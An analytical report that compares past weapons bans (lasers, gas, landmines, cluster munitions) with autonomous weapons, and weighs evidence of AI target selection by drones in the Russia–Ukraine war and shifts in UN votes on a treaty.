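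The protocol on blinding lasers appears to have held. *Precedent for Preemption*, a Human Rights Watch memorandum that recommends the ban as a model for autonomous weapons, says that nobody, including states outside the protocol, has produced blinding lasers or used them in armed conflict. Rosert and Sauer also call the ban preventive, but mention that some types of anti-personnel laser had reached the battlefield before 1995.

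Supporters of the laser ban struggled mostly with indifference. They made little progress while the weapon seemed remote and succeeded when production was imminent but no army had yet built its plans around it. The first step of the claim, that governments give up least by agreeing a ban at the beginning, may well be right, but they may not be willing to give up even that little until the threat is close.

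### Gas after the First World War

The heaviest users of poison gas agreed to ban it soon after the First World War. Britain, France, Italy, Japan and the United States signed a treaty banning its use in 1922, but the treaty never took effect because France did not ratify it. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 then imposed the same ban. States could still make and stockpile gas, and many, including Britain, France and the Soviet Union, declared that the ban would no longer bind them if an enemy broke it.

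Scharre and Lamberth find it astonishing how well the ban on gas held in the Second World War. Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas, yet none made significant use of gas in battle. The restraint did not protect people who could not retaliate. Japan used small amounts of gas against China, which had none, and Germany murdered people in gas chambers during the Holocaust.

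Both world wars began with a treaty against gas in place, so a treaty alone cannot explain the difference. Scharre and Lamberth think armies had learned from the First World War. Gas had caused less than 1 per cent of the deaths, protective gear made it much less lethal, and an army that used it could expect to be gassed in return. Governments had learned from experience that *b* was small, which made the second ban easier to keep than the first. If gas had won the First World War, that experience would have made the second ban harder to keep.

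In 1993 states finally agreed a treaty that also bans making and holding chemical weapons. Inspectors check compliance, and by 2022 they had verified the destruction of 99 per cent of declared stockpiles. Iran and Iraq joined after a war in which both had used gas extensively. Egypt, which had used it in Yemen in the 1960s, stayed out, and Syria used gas both before and after joining. Writing for the Hoover Institution, the legal scholar Lena Trabucco attributes the treaty's strength to its inspectors and to near-universal condemnation of the weapon. Gas also never became "central to military power", the point at which she says efforts to ban a technology usually collapse.

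### Landmines and cluster munitions

Anti-personnel landmines were very widely used when the campaign against them began in the early 1990s, and armies considered them indispensable. Scharre and Lamberth put the number at more than 110 million mines in 68 countries by the mid-1990s. A 1980 CCW protocol had tried to keep mines away from civilians by limiting where and how armies could lay them, but many armies had ignored it.

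The conference that adopted the laser protocol in 1995 had also met to strengthen the existing protocol on mines. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, it completed only the laser protocol. Just 14 states supported a complete ban on mines. Under the same consensus rule, the same governments banned a weapon that nobody had fielded but could not agree even on new limits for one that many of them had. This is the closest historical evidence to a controlled comparison, and it favours the claim that a ban must come before use. The comparison is imperfect because armies also valued mines far more than blinding lasers.

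In 1996 CCW members agreed stricter rules that still allowed mines, so the frustrated minority that wanted a ban began to negotiate elsewhere. That October, 75 states met in Ottawa, where Canada invited them to return the following year to negotiate a treaty. In those negotiations, states could decide by a two-thirds majority, and those that did not support a ban could attend only as observers. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty.

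Much of the evidence that persuaded governments to ban mines could only have come from mines being used. Field hospitals counted the injured, photographers showed people who had lost limbs, and studies found that mines had little effect on the outcome of conflicts. The end of the Cold War also helped. Scharre and Lamberth suspect that many governments felt they were giving up weapons they were not using anyway.

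By 2022, 164 states had joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, and members had removed or destroyed more than 53 million mines. The United States, Russia and China had not joined, although the United States pledged in 2014 not to use the weapon outside the Korean Peninsula. Rosert and Sauer credit the treaty with almost completely halting the use, production and trade of anti-personnel mines. They wrote this before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

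Cluster munitions scatter small bomblets over an area, and those that fail to explode can kill civilians years later. Armies valued them for hitting spread-out targets such as airfields. American aircraft bombed Laos from 1964 to 1973, and the Laotian government has reported that unexploded bombs made 37 per cent of the country's farmland unsafe. During the 1999 Kosovo campaign, American and British aircraft dropped about 380,000 bomblets. Even if only 5 per cent had failed, about 19,000 would have remained on the ground.

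Campaigners for a ban on cluster munitions left the CCW after one failed attempt to agree it there in 2006, according to World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’*. Only 25 states had backed a Swedish declaration for a ban at the CCW, but 94 signed the treaty in 2008 after negotiations led by Norway. Some governments shaped the treaty's definition to protect weapons they already owned. Australia, for example, made sure it could keep an artillery shell that releases two anti-tank submunitions. By 2022, 123 states had joined, 29 had destroyed their entire stocks, and no signatory had used the weapon. Syria, Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United States had stayed out, and the first three had used cluster munitions since 2008.

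Many states agreed to each treaty, while several of the most heavily armed refused. This is what one would expect if dependence on a weapon decided whether a state agreed to ban it. But a state that valued the weapon more would also have refused, even if it could have given it up easily, so it is impossible to tell from the membership lists which explanation is right.

### Successes before and after use

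Scharre and Lamberth do not record whether anyone had used a weapon before states tried to control it, so counting successes before and after use requires judging each case. Fifteen of their entries since 1899 are binding bans on a particular weapon, or on placing weapons in a particular environment, where it is reasonably clear whether the ban came before or after use. The table sorts these by timing and by Scharre and Lamberth's ratings. It omits limits on numbers, testing and exports, rules that ban only some uses of a weapon, and doubtful cases such as biological weapons and intermediate-range missiles.

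| Timing | Rated successful, at least in general | Rated failed or short-lived |
|---|---|---|
| Before significant use | Weapons in Antarctica; weapons on the moon; weapons of mass destruction in space; nuclear weapons on the seabed; environmental weapons; fragments that X-rays cannot detect; blinding lasers | Explosives from balloons; gas projectiles (1899) |
| After use | Expanding bullets; poison; gas (1925); chemical weapons (1993); landmines (1997); cluster munitions (2008) | None |

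Seven of the nine early bans held, as did all six late ones. The numbers are too small, and the sorting too rough, to show that late bans last longer. Some ratings are also generous. Scharre and Lamberth, for example, rate the cluster munitions treaty as generally successful, although states outside it still use the weapons. Four of the early successes kept weapons out of a place where no state had yet put them, which is easier than abolishing a weapon. Still, bans on weapons already in service are clearly not very rare, so the time for agreeing a ban cannot end when a weapon is first used.

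Whether a ban is complete seems to matter more than when it was agreed. Four entries omitted from the table are rules that allowed a weapon but restricted its use: the 1907 rule on undefended towns, the limits on submarine warfare between the world wars, and the 1980 protocols on landmines and incendiary weapons. Scharre and Lamberth rate none of them a clear success. They argue that soldiers and their enemies can understand "no gas", whereas a rule with exceptions tends to fail under the pressure of war. This is a bad sign for the ICRC's proposal to prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest.

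The comparison also has a selection problem. If governments readily ban weapons they do not want and deploy the ones they do, early bans will look durable and weapons in service will look hard to ban, even if use itself makes no difference. Laura Bruun, a researcher at SIPRI, suggests that something like this happened in the CCW. Bruun finds that the convention's outright prohibitions mainly cover weapons in which states had shown no military interest, such as blinding lasers. This slightly overstates the case for lasers, since two countries had products nearly ready for sale, but few armies wanted them enough to resist a ban.

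Late bans are also a biased sample, because states tend to ban a weapon in service after finding it less useful than they had hoped. The list also consists mostly of controls that states did agree, so it is much better evidence of whether bans lasted than of how often governments sought one and failed. If the time for agreeing a ban does close as a weapon spreads, the evidence would be in those failures.

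Scharre and Lamberth summarise work by two legal scholars, Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, on what makes a weapon hard to regulate. Watts includes wide deployment among six factors, which gives some support to the claim that mass adoption closes the time for agreeing bans. But both scholars consider a weapon's effectiveness the most important factor.

Natalie Nunn, a legal consultant, sees the record as a stronger argument for acting early. In the Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026), she contrasts lasers and undetectable fragments, which states banned early and in precise terms, with landmines, where regulation took longer and proved easier to reverse. Her comparison covers only weapons the CCW has dealt with, so it leaves out the 1899 declarations on balloons and gas, which failed even though they came early, and the 1925 gas protocol,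 which states agreed after gas had been used in war and largely kept.

Acting early also makes a ban harder to draft. Scharre and Lamberth recommend that a pre-emptive ban describe what a weapon is meant to do, as the laser protocol does, because states are unlikely to predict the technical details. Negotiators can define weapons already in use in detail, as they did for cluster munitions.

### Lasers and landmines as models for autonomous weapons

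In its memorandum on the laser ban, Human Rights Watch listed several concerns common to blinding lasers and autonomous weapons, including the danger that cheap weapons would spread to repressive governments and terrorists. It also noted that states had banned one kind of laser without hindering other kinds. Rosert and Sauer think the resemblance is weaker than it looks. They compared how the campaigns on lasers, landmines and autonomous weapons described the problem, whom they mobilised and where they negotiated, and concluded that the autonomous weapons campaign had copied the other two too closely.

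Their main objection is that autonomy is a function engineers can add to almost any weapon, rather than a kind of weapon. Lasers blind people and mines tear off limbs, so campaigners could describe the harm in a few words and show pictures of it, but autonomous weapons cause no characteristic injury.

The legal argument against autonomous weapons is also weaker than the one against landmines. Campaigners could say that a mine cannot tell a soldier from a child, but the same claim about autonomous weapons may become false as software improves. Rosert and Sauer would rely more on the argument that letting a machine decide whom to kill violates human dignity, however accurate the machine is. They would also call for a legal duty to keep weapons under human control instead of a ban, and would press the CCW to decide by majority vote, which they believe its rules permit. They saw little chance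 of success outside the CCW in 2020, when only 30 states supported a ban and no influential government had taken the lead, as Canada had on landmines and Norway on cluster munitions.

Rosert and Sauer compared an unfinished campaign with two that had succeeded. The comparison shows which advantages the newer campaign lacked, but not which of those were necessary, and they acknowledge that their method cannot rank them. Most of the obstacles they describe come from the nature of autonomy and would have been just as great in 2013. If their analysis is right, the campaign might have failed even if no army had ever sent autonomous drones into battle. Using the weapons could even remove some obstacles, because it can produce victims and photographs and make the weapons harder to dismiss as science fiction.

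### The withdrawals of 2025

In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty. Ukraine, already at war, announced it was suspending its obligations. In March that year Lithuania became the first state to leave the cluster munitions treaty. Nunn says governments reconsidered the landmine ban out of "strategic anxiety" and cites this as evidence that a ban can be fragile when governments consider the weapon useful.

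Dependence does not explain why the five states are leaving the landmine treaty, because they had destroyed their stockpiles years earlier and learned to plan without mines, so *k* was close to zero. All five border Russia, and its invasion of Ukraine led them to place more value on anything that might slow an advancing army. Much the same had happened with aircraft between 1899 and 1907, when governments abandoned a ban because they expected more from the weapon. The five states were also bound by a treaty that Russia, their most likely enemy, had never joined. By June 2022, Russia had used at least seven types of anti-personnel mine in Ukraine.

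Scharre and Lamberth saw this danger in 2022, noting that as early as 2014 Finland and Ukraine had raised the possibility of leaving the landmine treaty, and that other governments might doubt whether international goodwill was worth a lasting military disadvantage. The great majority of the treaty's more than 160 members remain, including Norway, which also borders Russia. But the members that left were among those most likely to have to fight a land war. If states had agreed a ban on autonomous weapons soon after 2013, Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine would have put it under the same strain.

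## What autonomy has been observed in the Russia–Ukraine war

A person still chooses the target in most drone attacks in Ukraine, so the treaty that campaigners proposed in 2013 would not have banned most of the drones there. How much the two armies would give up by accepting such a treaty now depends on how many of their drones select their own targets. Outsiders cannot count those reliably, because Ukraine assembles millions of small drones each year and two that look the same in the air may run different software.

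### Drone numbers

The Molniya, a small Russian strike drone that resembles a model aeroplane, shows how hard it is to count drones that use AI. NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026) reports that Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio expert who advises Ukraine's defence ministry, said in July 2026 that Ukraine shoots down 30,000 Molniyas a month and that Russia had begun to put AI on ordinary ones on every front. The figure does not separate Molniyas with AI from those without it, and "AI" could mean anything from holding a course to choosing a target.

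A few days earlier, Beskrestnov had announced that Russia was using an autonomous version of the Molniya in large numbers around the city of Zaporizhzhia. Levytska (2026), in *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia*, reported this along with a more modest claim that autonomous target selection was in the first stages of combat testing in both countries. The two claims are easiest to reconcile if many of the "autonomous" Molniyas fly themselves to a place that people have chosen but do little target selection themselves.

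*The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025), a report for the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, put Russian launches of one drone model that reportedly does select its own targets at 30 to 50 a day. That is 900 to 1,500 a month, or 3 to 5 per cent of the number of Molniyas that Ukraine says it shoots down in a month. The comparison is rough, because the first figure is more than a year older than the second and counts launches rather than losses.

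Casualty figures are even less useful as evidence of autonomy. Estimates of the share of casualties caused by drones show how much the armies rely on drones of every kind, and a wound from a piloted drone looks the same as a wound from one that chose its own target.

Official plans are better evidence of Russia's ambitions than of what it uses in the war. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that Russia aims to produce 130,000 large unmanned aircraft a year and expects to need a million drone specialists by 2030. Many of those jobs would be civilian, but the forecast suggests that the government does not expect software to replace the specialists soon.

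### From jamming to terminal guidance

A pilot who flies a drone by video depends on one radio link for the picture and another for commands. A jammer broadcasts noise on the same frequencies. If the noise drowns out the signal, the pilot's screen goes blank and the drone stops responding. The links are usually weakest at the end of the flight, when the drone is furthest from its pilot and drops behind hills or buildings, so a small jammer on a tank can protect it during the drone's final approach.

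Terminal guidance steers the drone over that last stretch. Once the pilot has marked the target, the software stores its image, searches for it in each new camera frame, and keeps the drone heading towards the target even if it moves. In CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025, Bondar estimated that autonomous navigation makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed. Recognition range had grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat.

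The defender can respond by jamming drones earlier in their flight. In the summer of 2024, the head of a Ukrainian drone company complained that Russia was placing jammers along the front line instead of near the targets, which made it hard to keep contact with a drone after launch. A pilot who loses the picture that early never sees the target and cannot mark it. Software can still navigate the drone to the target area by comparing the ground below with stored images, which is how Russian developers say their Tyuvik attack drone works. People can choose a building as the target before launch, but if the target is a truck that may have moved, the software on board has to select it. Jamming therefore creates demand first for terminal guidance and then, as it starts earlier in the flight, for autonomous target selection.

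Fibre-optic drones relieve much of this pressure. They unwind a thin glass cable that carries video and commands, so there is no radio link to jam and the pilot stays in control until impact. Russia began to cause Ukraine serious trouble with them in mid-2024. Stepanenko describes both armies turning to cable because target-recognition software was not ready, and by the spring of 2025 Ukraine was racing to match Russian production. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) treats Russia's cable-guided and autonomous drones as parts of one effort to overcome Ukrainian jamming.

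An army that can control its drones by cable instead of radio would give up less by accepting a ban on autonomous weapons, but cable is only a partial substitute for autonomy. It limits a drone's range and can snag or break. Every drone also still needs a pilot, and pilots have become prime targets. Cable might have been enough if jamming were the only reason for autonomy, but it doesn't help an army that is short of people.

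### What the Institute for the Study of War found in June 2025

Stepanenko concluded that neither Russia nor Ukraine was yet using AI drones at scale. Stepanenko's report uses that term only for drones that can identify and select targets or replan a flight without an operator. Terminal guidance falls mostly under what the report calls machine learning, meaning software that does one task it has been trained for. The main finding was therefore about autonomous target selection, although Stepanenko was also sceptical about terminal guidance.

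There were good reasons for the scepticism. Russia introduced image recognition on the Lancet-3, a munition that circles before attacking, in the second half of 2023. Footage from January 2024 showed a Lancet lock onto an armoured vehicle, swerve at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. In May 2025 a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such drones for almost two years called the technology "raw". It usually worked on longer-range fixed-wing drones, but small quadcopters had trouble getting within range, lost moving targets, and could not recognise anything at 500 metres, half of Bondar's average for combat. The difference probably reflects camera quality, and it is a reason not to treat any single figure as typical of a front with thousands of improvised models.

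Terminal guidance was in use by 2024. The Star's *The age of killer robots* (2024), which carries reporting by The New York Times, describes combat video, verified by the newspaper, of drones that flew themselves into Russian targets after a pilot had locked on. *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* reports that Bondar told Nover killer robots had not yet reached the battlefield.

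On 18 May 2025 a Ukrainian radio-warfare expert observed six Russian drones flying as a group, with wings painted in different colours so that they could recognise one another. Each had a three-kilogram warhead, a range of up to 80 kilometres, a high-resolution camera and a Jetson, a small computer made by the American company Nvidia. They reportedly navigated by the terrain, then detected, classified and selected targets without an operator's approval. Russia was launching these drones 30 to 50 times a day.

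Bondar's April 2026 study describes what appears to be the same model under the name V2U. Ukrainian technicians who took apart intercepted V2Us found computers capable of running recognition software but no equipment for an operator to control the drone. From this and the drones' behaviour, Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system in combat and has continued to do so despite civilian casualties. She used open sources, including more than 150 Russian Telegram channels, and checked them in interviews with Ukrainian soldiers. Such evidence can support little more than "likely", because an observer watching a drone dive on a vehicle cannot see whether software chose the vehicle or people had programmed the location. Her finding is compatible with Stepanenko's, because a few dozen launches a day, in what Stepanenko calls test configurations, are real use of autonomous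 target selection but still a tiny part of the drone war.

### Developments by late 2026

Over the following year, terminal guidance went from being new and troublesome to being closer to standard equipment. By January 2026, drones on both sides sometimes completed the last seconds of an attack on their own, according to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026). Ukraine's Khartiia brigade has described using the Bumblebee, a drone made by Swift Beat, which is owned by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Its software helps distinguish a target, locks onto it and steers the drone to it, with or without a pilot, even under jamming. This account comes from LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* ("It is already impossible to stop the development", 2026), an interview with the communications director of The Fourth Law. The Fourth Law is a Ukrainian company that makes such systems,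 so the title is best read as a supplier's opinion.

Software has also begun to detect targets before people do. *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, an October 2026 report by Kuzakov and Martyshchenko for Radio Svoboda, quotes a Ukrainian who says that the AI spots a target from a kilometre away and draws a square around it, while the pilot may not even see it. A pilot who accepts the square has formally chosen the target, but how much of a choice that is depends on whether the pilot can see what is inside the square. A rule about who presses the button would not capture that difference.

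Ground robots also spread quickly, but with less autonomy. In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukrainian robots had carried out more than 22,000 missions at the front in three months, and he counted each mission as a life saved. The Moscow Times (2026) describes the robots as remote-controlled or semi-autonomous, and says their jobs include reconnaissance, clearing mines and delivering supplies or explosives. An army can come to depend heavily on such robots without any of them choosing whom to attack, so a ban on autonomous weapons would leave nearly all of these missions lawful.

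Ukraine has opened its battlefield recordings to companies that train AI. More than 100 companies had access to a data room run by Brave1, the government's defence technology agency, by June 2026, according to a post reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). The recordings in the post are thermal and ordinary video of aerial targets, taken by day and night and in all weathers, for training software to hunt enemy drones. Ukrainian engineers have used more than two million hours of footage for training in all, according to the Cairo Review's *Governing AI Under Fire in Ukraine*. If Ukraine later joined a ban, it could scrap its drones but would struggle to take back the data, and companies would keep software already trained to recognise targets.

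*In Ukraine, Cornered by US Supplied Hornet Drones, Russia Bounces Back* (2026), a post on a commentator's blog, claims that American-made Hornet drones autonomously hunt, recognise, prioritise and attack vehicles on Russian supply routes, and that they have severely restricted the flow of fuel and ammunition to the front. If this is true, autonomous target selection was a central part of a Ukrainian campaign by June 2026. But a blog post is weak evidence for such a large claim, and descriptions of a drone's abilities often go beyond how soldiers use it.

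### The test of 2024

In June 2026 New Scientist published Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy's account of how ten Ukrainian drones had killed Russian soldiers two years earlier with nobody choosing the targets. He spoke to the magazine at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy.

According to dev.ua's retelling in *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians*, the military launched ten quadcopters near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, two cities in eastern Ukraine. The drones flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched for targets by itself. People had chosen the area and the moment, and the software chose everything else. Kokhanovskyy said that "everything it sees will be killed", which suggests that the software did little to distinguish between targets.

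The drones sent back no video and had no other link to their operators. According to Niles in *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, the company later sent piloted drones to the area to learn what had happened and found two dead soldiers and a destroyed truck. Ukrainian military officials did not answer the magazine's questions about the incident.

This is thin evidence for what may have been the first killings of their kind. The pilots who looked afterwards saw bodies and a wreck, but could not tell how many of the ten drones had hit anything, what the software had classified its targets as, or whether something else on a busy part of the front had killed the two men. They also could not tell whether either soldier had been wounded or trying to surrender. Gerald Mako, a researcher at Cambridge, argues in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine*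 (2026) that drones without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, making violations harder to verify and easier to deny. Kokhanovskyy also has a stake in autonomous weapons. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported in June that he is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones and believes Ukraine should relax its rules.

Kokhanovskyy's company did not repeat the test, and he says that existing restrictions stopped the project from going further. An academic who spoke to New Scientist concluded instead that the test must have shown that drones are more effective with people in the loop. Ten expensive drones for two soldiers and a truck would be a poor return if most of the drones found nothing, and a manufacturer has reason to blame the rules rather than its product. Nothing made public so far shows which explanation is right, so it is unclear whether a national limit restrained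 a country fighting for its survival or whether the drones worked too poorly without people in the loop for the limit to matter much.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

There is far more physical evidence for the Russian strike on 6 July 2026. About six Molniya drones were flying together towards Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine. One headed for a petrol station, failed to get round a nearby building, hit a wall and exploded. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

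In the New York Times investigation *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) reconstructed how the drone worked from interviews with Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators. People programmed it to fly to that particular petrol station and trained its software to recognise certain kinds of objects. Once it was close, the software chose which object to hit, most likely the propane tanks. Bondar told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Her April study had already mentioned civilian casualties from the V2U. Both statements can be true if those earlier victims were wounded rather than killed, or if nobody had documented their deaths to the same standard.

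The findings differ in how much they prove and in who could check them.

| Finding | What it supports | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| No antenna and no radio signals | No pilot was steering the drone | Ukrainian officials and experts |
| A camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer | The drone could analyse images in flight | Nvidia identified the computer from photographs of two other drones |
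| Stored pictures of the terrain | The drone could navigate by landmarks | Ukrainian officials, who found the data unencrypted |
| Code naming the types of target | The software could pick out an object by its type | Ukrainian officials |

Only the code points to autonomous target selection. A drone without an antenna could be flying to fixed coordinates. Bondar calls the Nvidia Jetson module "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI, but a Jetson can also run terminal guidance. The Insider reports that Ukrainian intelligence found one in a Russian cruise missile, and Nvidia sells the module to students and start-ups for a few hundred dollars. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, points out that the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians; its reporters photographed two others that had failed to explode. Ukraine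 has reason to publicise Russian abuses, but the officials' account is detailed and consistent with evidence from other wreckage before July.

Even if the account is correct in every detail, it is debatable whether the drone selected its own target, because people chose the petrol station and the software arguably chose only where on it to strike. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called the drone a "preprogrammed tool" trained to track specific objects. Aurel Sari's test is whether the machine identifies the particular object as a target. By that test, the drone would be an autonomous weapon because it identified the propane tank. A government that wanted to keep such drones could reply that the station was the target and that a person had picked it. Negotiators would have to decide how large an area people may designate before the software's choice inside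 it counts as a choice of target.

The software seems to have killed three people by steering into a wall, not by mistaking them for something else. A pilot with a poor picture might have done the same. If the petrol station had no military use, the attack was unlawful whether a person or software picked the tank. Rosert and Sauer argued that autonomous weapons lack a characteristic injury that campaigners could show the public. Campaigners now have a named victim and a photograph of the computer, but Bubynets died much as thousands of other Ukrainian civilians have died in Russian air strikes.

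### Ukraine's policy and its tests

Ukraine's official position is that it does not field systems that can select and attack targets without a person. Its rules forbid using AI in the final stage of an attack on enemy personnel, according to dev.ua's account of New Scientist's reporting. At the press event where Kokhanovskyy described his test, officials said that AI helps identify targets and plan attacks, but humans make the final decision. The Cairo Review says Brave1 checks that the projects it supports comply with the laws of war.

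Ukraine's tests are hard to reconcile with the broadest version of that position. Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as defence minister, told The New York Times in July 2026 that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system. Meduza reports that Ukrainian forces are trying out AI that selects its own targets in Crimea. No deaths from those attacks are known. New Scientist had reported in 2023 that Ukrainian drones were finding and attacking vehicles without human help.

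A narrower reading of the rule removes most of the conflict. If the rule protects only people, software is allowed to choose a vehicle, even though a vehicle at the front usually has people in it. If "field" means regular issue to troops, a trial in Crimea does not count as fielding. The 2024 test fits neither exception well, because it killed two soldiers in an actual attack. It would have broken the present rule if the rule already existed then. Ukraine may therefore be limiting how widely it uses autonomous target selection while continuing to learn how to do it.

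Officials at the embassy event indicated that the government was discussing with defence companies how the rules on human control might be relaxed, according to Tom's Hardware. The rules may still constrain those companies, which would not need to ask for changes if nobody enforced the rules. But the discussions suggest that Ukraine regards human control in its own forces as a policy it can revise when the war requires it, and a treaty would remove that freedom.

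### Which bans would forbid routine practice

Terminal guidance is much more common than autonomous target selection. When the Zaporizhzhia investigation appeared in August 2026, Meduza wrote that the armies had so far used machine vision at scale only for the last stage of an attack, after an operator had chosen the target. The reports of mass deployment around Zaporizhzhia may mean this is changing on the Russian side, but they do not show how many of the drones choose their own targets. The possible bans would therefore affect the two armies very differently.

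| What a ban might forbid | What it would stop in this war | How common that is |
|---|---|---|
| All small armed drones | Piloted, cable-guided and self-guided attacks | The ordinary practice of both armies |
| Software steering after the pilot loses contact | Terminal guidance | Common and spreading |
| Weapons that select their own targets | The V2U, Molniyas that choose what to hit, Ukraine's trials in Crimea | A small share, mostly in tests |
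| Weapons that select people as targets | The kind of attack Kokhanovskyy described | One reported test |

Hardly anyone in the treaty talks proposes either of the first two. The third is close to what the campaign asked for in 2013, and the weapons it would forbid are still rare. Neither army has organised its infantry around drones that choose their own targets, so *k*, the harm from giving them up, is probably low for both. They would mainly lose *b*, the advantage they expect from such drones in the future. That expectation may be enough to make them refuse a ban, but it existed before the war and is a different obstacle from dependence.

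A ban on weapons that select people, one of the two prohibitions the ICRC wants, would restrict the armies least, but it might not cover the best-documented case. The drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia reportedly had software that targeted propane tanks, not people. To cover that case, a negotiator would have to rely on the ICRC's other prohibition, on unpredictable weapons, and show that nobody could have foreseen the drone hitting the wall.

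Ukrainian companies have begun to sell interceptor drones that find and attack Russian drones by themselves, and Brave1's data room exists partly to improve them. An interceptor that selects its own target would be an autonomous weapon under the definition in the Geneva draft, even though its target is uncrewed. If autonomous target selection first becomes routine in defence against drones, a ban without an exception for that use would soon require Ukraine to give up protection for its cities. An exception would leave the interceptors' cameras, computers and software in service, and engineers could retrain the software to look for trucks.

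The CSIS paper *Defining Autonomy* (2026) would widen the definition further, to include software that combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike, whatever weapon is used. By that definition, the number of drones without antennas understates how far autonomy has come, because a network could choose the targets for drones that pilots still fly. A treaty using that definition would also cover command systems that both armies use every day.

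## How states' positions on autonomous weapons moved as use spread

The main opponents of a treaty on autonomous weapons already opposed one before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. When the expert group of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons discussed opening treaty negotiations in August 2018, Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States spoke most firmly against it. In December 2021, an American official told the group that a non-binding code of conduct would be a better way forward. If the spread of drones during the war ended the chance of a ban, some governments that had been open to a treaty before the invasion should have turned against one.

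The American position had barely changed five years later. The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026), a Reuters report from the eve of the November 2026 conference, lists the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules. They argued that existing humanitarian law, which governs how wars may be fought, was sufficient. The United States proposed five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement.

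Meanwhile, the expert group's task moved gradually closer to drafting a treaty. Its December 2021 mandate was to elaborate "possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 governments asked it to formulate the elements of an instrument, and in November 2026 they asked it to elaborate the instrument. Under the consensus rule, Russia and the United States could have blocked any of these steps but did not. The last two came while drones in Ukraine were becoming more autonomous. But an "instrument" can be a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines, and governments have never settled which they mean.

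### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly also debates autonomous weapons, but under different rules. All 193 member states can vote in its First Committee, which handles disarmament, and no single state can block a resolution. The committee has voted on the subject every autumn since 2023.

| Committee vote | What the resolution asked for | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
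| November 2023 | A report collecting governments' views | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| November 2024 | Consultations in New York | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| November 2025 | Completion of the expert group's text, with a view to future negotiations | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| October 2026 | An advance to negotiations on an instrument | 163 | 5 | 9 |

These committee votes are comparable only with one another, because the full Assembly votes on each resolution again in December, when different delegations are absent. In 2023 the resolution won 164 votes in committee and 152 in the Assembly seven weeks later. Comparing that Assembly vote with the committee's 163 in October 2026 would give an apparent gain of eleven supporters, although support in the committee fell by one.

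The dip in 2025 was mostly because fewer states voted, 169 compared with 177 in each of the other years. The share in favour stayed between 91 and 93 per cent throughout, although each resolution went further than the last. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that use of the weapons was reducing support for a treaty among governments in general. But a government gives up little by voting in favour, because the resolutions are not binding and the latest one left open whether the instrument would be a treaty.

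Russia and Belarus voted against all four resolutions. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) lists Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States as the five opponents of the latest resolution. India, which opposed the first, is not on that list.

The United States supported the 2023 resolution and opposed those of 2025 and 2026, the clearest change by any major power. The change followed Donald Trump's return to the presidency in January 2025 and fits his wider hostility to controls on AI. In September 2026 he said the world should not "kill the golden goose", according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026). Under his predecessor, American officials had also resisted a treaty, so the change in voting reflects which UN resolutions Washington will tolerate more than its view of a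 binding ban.

### Counts of states that favour a treaty

Campaigners' own counts of supportive states have risen steeply. In 2020 about 30 states supported a ban. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026), as the 2013 campaign is now called, counted more than 70 that were ready to negotiate from the expert group's draft. These included 66 of the CCW's 128 parties, just over half. In November, halfway through the Review Conference, the campaign reported a higher figure in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

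The three figures measure different positions. The 30 states wanted a ban. The 70 had said they would start negotiating from a particular text with narrow prohibitions. According to Jurist, the 98 either supported a binding instrument or were merely "open to" negotiating one. Some of the growth is therefore real and some comes from a lower bar for inclusion, but the published totals do not show how much comes from each.

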